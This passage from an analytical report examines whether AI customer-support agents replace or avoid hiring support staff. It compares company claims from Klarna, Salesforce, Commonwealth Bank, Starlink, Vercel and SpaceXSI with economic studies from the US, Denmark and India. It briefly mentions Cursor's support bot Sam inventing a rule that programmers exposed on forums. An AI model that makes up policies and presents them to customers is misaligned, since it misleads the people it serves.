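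Klarna's total workforce shrank by 49% from late 2022 to late 2025, while its revenue rose by 104%, according to its results for the fourth quarter of 2025. The workforce figure covers every department, and the period begins more than a year before the assistant went live, so it can't show how many support jobs the assistant replaced. Klarna's reversal was narrow, since it gave up on doing without people but kept the software and has since extended its use of AI. In November, it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

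### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Salesforce sells business software, including an AI agent called Agentforce, which it also uses to support its own customers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company's support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said the AI handled about half of customer conversations, with satisfaction scores close to those of human staff. The 44% drop in staff is roughly what one might expect if the AI took over half the team's work.

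Headlines often reported this as 4,000 layoffs. Salesforce said that it was receiving fewer support cases, no longer needed to fill every support engineer vacancy, and had moved hundreds of people into sales and other customer-facing work. The reduction therefore included transfers and unfilled vacancies, and it is unclear how many people lost their jobs. Salesforce has kept investing in support agents, and its purchase of Fin's maker in September 2026 gave it a second one to sell alongside Agentforce.

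Commonwealth Bank's cuts were far smaller but went wrong much faster. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, conceded that the jobs were not redundant and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay.

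Even the bank's own figure gave weak support for the cuts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week take about 333 hours, which is enough work for nine full-time employees. The calls would have occupied 45 people only if each took about 50 minutes. The bank may have expected calls to keep falling, but then it would have been basing the cuts on a forecast.

The union could expose the mistake because its members worked in the queue and had a reason to speak up. Avoided hiring has no such witnesses, because the 200 people SpaceXSI might have hired don't know who they are. No tribunal will ask the company to justify the number, either.

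### Starlink's phone agent

The agent on Starlink's phone line is separate from the operation built around Grok Bot and runs on Grok Voice, a spoken-conversation model. xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) reported in April that this agent resolved 70% of support inquiries "with no human in the loop".

Starlink's 70% is weak evidence about the merged SpaceXSI and Cursor team. Starlink's call-center agent has 28 specific tools, such as one that looks up addresses, whereas Grok Bot signs in to the programs that support staff already use. The Starlink agent can ship replacement hardware and grant service credits without human approval. Many of its callers are older people in rural areas who prefer the telephone, according to xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026). A caller whose dish has failed may need a diagnostic test and a new dish, while a programmer whose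 coding agent has failed may need someone to read the code.

The measure is different too. By August the company was reporting "voice containment", which normally means the share of calls that end without reaching a person. That includes calls where the caller hangs up in frustration as well as calls the agent resolves alone, so the resolution rate can't be higher than the containment rate for the same calls.

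The August figures are inconsistent. A summary box gives 15,000 weekday calls and 60% containment, while the text below it gives about 20,000 calls and around 70%. Both versions leave about 6,000 calls for people (40% of 15,000 or 30% of 20,000). Even when an AI agent contains most calls, the rest can require a large staff. If these calls last ten minutes each, they add up to 1,000 hours of conversation every weekday, or 125 people talking for eight hours without a break.

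The figures also show no clear improvement since April. SpaceXSI upgraded the agent in July and said that tests on Starlink's own line had shown a "significant increase" in containment, as Benzinga reported. Yet containment in August was no higher than the resolution rate in April. The company may have called containment "resolution" in April, the later figure may include sales calls, or the box may be out of date.

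The number of calls the agent answers will overstate the number of jobs it replaces, because not every call replaced a conversation with a human. Starlink had long relied on online tickets and drew criticism for offering little live help. The new hotline also dropped a rule that callers had to verify the phone number on their account before getting help, according to Tech Newsday. An easier phone line attracts calls that nobody would have made before. This is probably an improvement for customers, especially as they can still ask for a person to call back, and in one test a person did so within minutes.

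### Software companies with similar customers

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells tools to the programmers who build them, has customers more like Cursor's. In February, gu-log's *Vercel's AI Support Hits 87.6% Autonomous Resolution* (2026) relayed the figure in its title, along with the chief executive's view that 100% would come next. A blog post about an executive's claim is thin evidence, but it describes an interesting way to reduce tickets. If 100 people complain about the same feature, the AI can write a bug report, engineers can fix the feature, and those tickets stop coming.

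Fixing the faults that cause tickets can make the resolution rate look worse. Suppose the AI resolves 876 of 1,000 tickets, and engineers then fix a fault that was causing 200 of the easy ones. The AI now resolves 676 of 800, or 84.5%. Its rate has fallen by about three points, although 200 customers no longer have a problem and human staff have the same amount of work. A company that pursued a 100% rate for its own sake would have a reason to leave such faults unfixed.

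OpenAI's position is the most like SpaceXSI's, because it is also an AI company using its own models to keep up with very fast growth. OpenAI (2025) described its support system in a series about its internal tools, and said the company received millions of requests a year, with volume growing "by multiples annually".

OpenAI's numbers also give some idea of how often people write to an AI company. Even nine million requests a year from 200 million users would be less than one for every 20 users. The estimate of 200 avoided hires holds only if one in every five to ten new Grok Bot users writes in each month. Paying customers of an unfinished agent surely need more help than people who use a free chatbot, but the gap is so large that 200 still looks high.

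| Company | Jobs cut, hiring avoided or staff moved | Share handled by AI | Evidence on quality | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Layoffs and a hiring pause; AI said to do the work of 700, later 853, agents | Two-thirds of chats | Company reports satisfaction equal to human agents'; an analyst reports complaints about generic answers | Resumed hiring human agents in May 2025, kept the AI |
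| Salesforce | Support staff down from 9,000 to about 5,000, partly through unfilled vacancies and transfers | About half of conversations | Chief executive reports similar satisfaction scores | None announced in 2025 |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 job cuts announced | Unclear; bank claimed 2,000 fewer calls a week | Union reported rising calls and overtime | Bank withdrew the cuts in August 2025 |
| Starlink | Unclear | 60% to 70% of calls | Containment, which includes callers who give up | None known; callers can ask for a person |
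| Vercel | Unclear | 87.6% of support, according to its chief executive | Unclear | None known |
| SpaceXSI | No hires; about 200 said to be avoided | Unclear | Internal evaluations, with no published scores | None known by early December 2026 |

### How unusual is SpaceXSI's claim?

SpaceXSI's claim is less extraordinary than it sounds, assuming people handled every ticket before. If tickets rise from 100 to 275 and staff can still handle only 100, the AI has to resolve the other 175, or 64% of the total. Klarna reported about the same share in 2024 with a much older model, and Starlink's share is similar.

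For the claim to hold, the AI must resolve a larger share of tickets now if it was already resolving some before. If it had been resolving half, people were handling only 50 of the original 100, and the AI would now have to resolve 225 of 275, or 82%. Among the companies in the table, only Vercel reports a higher share. Cursor's email bot was answering customers in 2025, so AI was probably already resolving some of SpaceXSI's tickets. This calculation assumes that the new tickets are as difficult as the old ones and that staff work no faster. If many of the new tickets were simple questions, the AI would need to resolve a smaller share.

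Cursor's customers also differ from Klarna's shoppers and Starlink's callers. A programmer can usually copy the exact error message and describe the steps that led to it, which gives an agent more information than "my internet is down". Programmers are also more likely to notice a wrong answer, and in 2025 they exposed Sam's invented rule by discussing it on public forums. But they can often solve simple problems themselves, so the questions they send may be harder than Klarna's, many of which Leggett described as "highly repetitive and fairly simple".

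This advantage may shrink as the customers change. Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in October that businesses were the fastest-growing group of Grok Bot users and that they used it for sales and marketing as well as engineering, Osmonbekov reported. On October 12 the company introduced a subscription combining Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium, according to SpaceXSI's list of announcements. More of the people writing to support will presumably be ordinary X subscribers. Their questions may be easier, but they will be less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

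Rapid growth gave SpaceXSI one advantage over Klarna. Its support workload grew so much that it could introduce AI without dismissing employees who knew its products and could correct the agent's mistakes. Klarna lost some of that knowledge and then had to recruit. SpaceXSI has said that it hired nobody, but not whether anyone left. Still, it had little reason to let experienced support staff go while tickets were multiplying.

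Like SpaceXSI, Salesforce and OpenAI report on AI that they sell. Klarna was a customer of OpenAI, but it also had a reason to report good results because it was preparing for a share sale. Outsiders could check Klarna's claims against the customer service spending it published each quarter. SpaceX is a listed company too, but one support team's wages would barely show in the results of a division that takes in billions of dollars a quarter.

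The greatest difference is that Klarna's assistant has a longer record. After one month, it also seemed to have no serious drawbacks, and Klarna had published better evidence for it than SpaceXSI has for Grok Bot, including a satisfaction score and a rate of repeat inquiries. Klarna began hiring human agents again about 16 months after launching the assistant. SpaceXSI's merged support team will have existed for 16 months in December 2027.

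## What does research say about AI and support jobs?

SpaceXSI's claim covers one team over about five weeks. Economists have studied the same question using records on thousands of support workers and millions of other employees. The largest American study points to slower hiring of young people rather than mass dismissals, while a Danish study finds almost no effect from employers' adoption of AI. Most of this research examines either chatbots that help people work or whole groups of occupations, so it provides little evidence about agents that close tickets on their own.

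### Four uses for the same saving

Suppose an AI tool lets each member of a 100-person support team handle 25% more tickets. If the number of tickets stays the same, everyone can keep their job and give customers faster or more careful answers. The company could instead shrink the team to 80 people, who can now do all the work, either by dismissing 20 people or by not replacing those who leave. If tickets rise by 25%, the company can keep its 100 people and skip the 25 hires it would otherwise have needed.

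| Effect | Team afterwards | Announced layoffs | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping existing staff | 100 | 0 | Speed and quality of answers, perhaps pay |
| Cutting jobs | 80 | 20 | Layoff counts and employment figures |
| Not replacing leavers | 80 | 0 | Employment figures and hiring rates |
| Avoided hiring | 100 | 0 | Only in a comparison with similar teams that lack the tool |

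SpaceXSI estimates that it avoided 200 hires. The tool in the example is equally good in all four cases, so the number of jobs a company cuts or avoids adding depends on its growth and its managers' choices as well as its AI.

### Jobs that nobody loses

Avoided hiring is hard to verify because it depends on a forecast. To say that AI avoided 25 hires, a company has to estimate how many tickets each new employee would have handled and assume that it would have approved all 25, when it might have approved only ten. The best evidence would be a hiring plan approved before the company had the tool, but outsiders rarely see one. A company may also stop hiring because business is poor, and payroll figures alone can't distinguish the two causes.

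Layoff counts don't include avoided hiring. On December 1, 2026, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs reported 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the count includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never posted and teams that shrank as people left. Even if SpaceXSI's estimate of 200 avoided hires were exactly right, it would add nothing to the total.

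The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs estimated, using its own model, that AI's net drag on employment in affected industries was about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The two figures cover different periods and use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure avoided hiring. But the larger drag is consistent with layoffs being only part of the effect.

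Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs to pay for AI that does none of the work those employees did. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves.

By his firm's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a fall of 97%. Business use of AI was still rising slowly, so the fall probably has more to do with when companies announced cuts and how they explained them than with what AI could do. A low count in one month is weak evidence that AI has stopped affecting jobs.

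Customer service is one of the few fields where Goldman Sachs sees AI holding down employment, along with marketing, graphic design and some tech jobs. In August, the bank found that AI was visibly slowing hiring, but only in "a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Lichtenberg gives no separate figure for customer service.

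### What an assistant did for support staff

One of the best-known studies of generative AI in the workplace is about customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, and the worker decided what to send. Because the company introduced it in stages, the economists could compare workers who had it with colleagues who didn't have it yet.

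The assistant raised the number of problems that workers resolved per hour by about 14%, according to a summary in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most experienced gained little. A likely reason is that the assistant gave other workers the methods that the best workers already used.

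The effect on quality was less clear. Customers' sentiment improved, but average satisfaction and the share of problems resolved barely changed, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. That experiment also produced signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work. This could matter at SpaceXSI if its Bots take the routine tickets and leave the hard ones to experienced staff, whom an assistant seems to help least.

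*Generative AI at Work* measures how much an AI assistant helped existing staff, but not how the number of jobs changed. A 14% gain in problems solved per hour would let a company handle the same number of problems with about 12% fewer hours. However, workers with the assistant quit less often, so a company that hoped to shrink its team by not replacing leavers would have to wait longer.

The study came out in 2023, so its data predate agents like Grok Bot, and the gain it found is much smaller than the one SpaceXSI claims. A team that handled 100 tickets a day would handle 114 if it became 14% faster. SpaceXSI's figures imply 275, so something other than faster staff has to account for the remaining 161. The natural explanation is that Grok Bot resolves tickets alone, which the assistant in the study never did.

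### Young workers in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies employment using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

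Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as much as in the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

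Most of the gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. A layoff tracker would have shown almost none of this. But it is hard to tell from the payroll data whether employers avoided new hiring or didn't replace workers who left, because both appear as people who were not hired.

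Changes in employment also depended on how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people used Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to AI from those where they mostly worked with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and didn't show the same pattern in the second. Customer support is one of the exposed occupations in which young people's employment fell. This distinction suggests that the good results of the support workers' assistant may not carry over to agents that answer customers themselves.

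The economists don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. In one comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the difference halved to nine points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is also good at tasks that use the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

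Official statistics provide weaker evidence. The US government's monthly employment survey includes too few people in each combination of age and occupation to give precise estimates. The larger American Community Survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, which is within the margin of error. The gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources agree much more closely within professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. These industries include software companies, but many call centers serve other industries.

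### Denmark's small effects

ADP's records don't identify employers, so the American economists couldn't check which firms had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard were able to check this in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024.

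They then compared how adopters and non-adopters had changed since ChatGPT came out. If hours grew by 3% both at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and at those that didn't, the estimated effect would be zero, even if the first group had been larger all along. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It accounts for permanent differences between the two groups, but it can mislead if the groups would have changed at different rates even without AI.

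The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire fewer people or lose more workers. The first version of the study was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025).

Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 93% of workers had tried them at work and 28% used them daily. Across all workplaces, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking AI's output or fitting it into the company's procedures. In most Danish workplaces, AI seems to have helped existing staff without changing their number much.

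Jobs for young people became scarcer in customer support in Denmark, as they did in several other occupations exposed to AI. But the share of early-career workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Across the exposed occupations, that share fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points, or about a quarter of the decline.

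The result is less certain for support jobs because estimates for a single occupation have wide margins of error. The survey also asked workers about chatbots that they or their colleagues used. A company whose bot answers customers directly may never have encouraged its support staff to use chatbots, so the study could have counted it as a non-adopter.

### Why the two studies differ

The American and Danish studies both find that young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. They differ mainly on whether AI is responsible, largely because the American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares employers within the same occupation.

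Suppose two companies each used to hire ten junior support workers a year. One adopts an AI tool and hires eight. The other has no tool yet but expects to buy one soon, so it also hires eight. A study of occupations would find that hiring in support had fallen by 20%, while a study comparing adopters with non-adopters would find no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible explanation for the Danish decline. However, a weak economy could also have led both companies to hire fewer people, regardless of AI.

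The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones. AI products improved greatly in that time and the American gap widened, so the American study is more relevant to 2026, although the Danish study is better evidence of chatbots' effects in their first two years. Neither study tests agents that handle tickets from arrival to closure.

Neither study could confirm SpaceXSI's 200 avoided hires. In a sample of four million employees, 200 missing jobs would be one in 20,000. Researchers could use the Danish method to test such claims if many companies adopted AI support agents at different times. They could then compare support hiring at those companies with hiring at similar companies that had not yet adopted an agent, and the results would be much better evidence than each company's own forecast.

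### India and the Philippines

Many American companies buy customer support from firms in India and the Philippines. If an AI agent takes work that would have gone to those firms, the loss won't appear in US job statistics.

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI voice agents in India increasingly handle the simplest calls, such as password resets, payment reminders and questions about orders. These calls don't require the most advanced models. People still handle calls in which a customer raises several problems or switches between languages.

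Ravindran and colleagues say that an Indian support worker costs four to five times as much per minute as a professionally managed voice agent, but the prices they list suggest a smaller gap. A worker costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including office space and management, and the AI costs 4 to 9. The worker costs about twice as much at the midpoints of these ranges, and the cheapest workers cost less than the most expensive AI. Price guides that cover the Philippines as well as India give a similar range for human workers. All of these prices are rough because they come from industry guides.

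The gap may also shrink. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2030 resolving a customer's issue with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than it costs with many offshore workers, partly because AI companies will stop subsidizing their prices. Musk's complaint about the cost of running Grok Bot makes this forecast more plausible. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, and simple calls don't need the newest models.

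Gartner expects AI agents to resolve 80% of common customer service problems without a person by 2029, but to reduce operating costs by only about 30%. Labor can account for up to 95% of a contact center's costs, so a 30% saving would leave most of the staff in place unless spending on AI offset the savings from larger staff cuts. Resolving 80% of common problems doesn't necessarily remove 80% of jobs, because the remaining problems take longer.

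There is less evidence on employment. India's top IT firms added a net of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year. That looks like companies avoiding hiring or not replacing people who leave, but these firms do much more than customer support, and weak demand for their services could have had the same effect. Ravindran and colleagues present their cases as illustrations, not a representative sample. It is unclear how many support jobs AI has eliminated or prevented in either country.

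### Does cheaper support create more work?

Some economists think AI will not necessarily reduce employment, even where it makes workers much more productive. If a service becomes cheaper, people may want more of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the effect on jobs depends partly on how much demand changes in response.

If an AI tool reduces the staff time each ticket takes, support jobs increase only if the number of tickets grows by a larger factor than the time per ticket shrinks. Suppose the tool halves the time per ticket. If the number of tickets rises by 40%, the company needs only 70% as many people as before. If tickets double, it needs the same number, and if they triple, it needs 50% more.

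Lowering the cost of support could increase demand for it, even though customers rarely pay for it directly and so aren't attracted by a lower price. People who expect a quick answer may ask about problems they used to put up with. A company may offer live help to customers who previously had only a help page, or open a telephone line, as Starlink did. Lower support costs could also make the product cheaper, which would bring in more customers with questions.

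The reply to this argument is that an AI agent can handle the additional tickets too. When a tool merely speeds up the staff, every new ticket still needs some of a person's time. When an agent resolves a ticket alone, it needs none. If an agent resolves a share *p* of all tickets, and the rest take people as long as before, the number of tickets must grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

to keep the same number of people busy.

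| Share the agent resolves alone | Growth in tickets needed to keep all staff busy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 64% | about 2.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The demand argument is therefore reasonable for an assistant that makes staff 14% faster, because tickets need to grow by only 14% to preserve every job. It is much less convincing for an agent that resolves 90% of tickets, because they would need to grow tenfold. Customers are unlikely to ask that many more questions just because answers come faster, and a company that fixes the faults behind its tickets will get fewer.

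New kinds of work could make up some of the difference. Ravindran and colleagues list escalation specialists and designers of AI conversations among the jobs that AI is creating. About a third of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly. SpaceXSI's support staff also have to approve batches of tickets and correct the Bots' mistakes. But these tasks need far fewer people than answering every ticket by hand, because otherwise there would be little point in using the agent.

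SpaceXSI's experience tests only part of the demand argument. The company attributes its extra tickets to the merger, a wider range of products and new users, and the incidents that Bowie and Hopkinson describe added more. None of these is a result of cheaper support. To test whether cheaper support creates its own demand, SpaceXSI would have to check whether customers with the same products and the same number of faults wrote in more often once answers became faster.

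In a broader sense, AI did create demand here, because many of the new customers came for Grok Bot and needed help using it. In the past, a product that grew this fast would almost certainly have created support jobs. If SpaceXSI's account is accurate, this one created none on the support team in its first weeks, which favors the view that agents can absorb extra volume. Five weeks is too short to settle the question.

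Growth in tickets also protected the existing staff's jobs. If people handled every ticket before, the Bot now resolves about 64% of them. If ticket volume had stayed the same, the team would have had only 36% of its former work, and SpaceXSI might have cut jobs or stopped replacing people who left.

That could still happen if the Bot improves faster than the business grows. Suppose the team used to handle 100 tickets a day and now receives 275. If the Bot's share rose from 64% to 80% and the volume stayed at 275, people would handle only 55 tickets a day. Volume would have to reach 500 tickets a day to keep the whole team busy.
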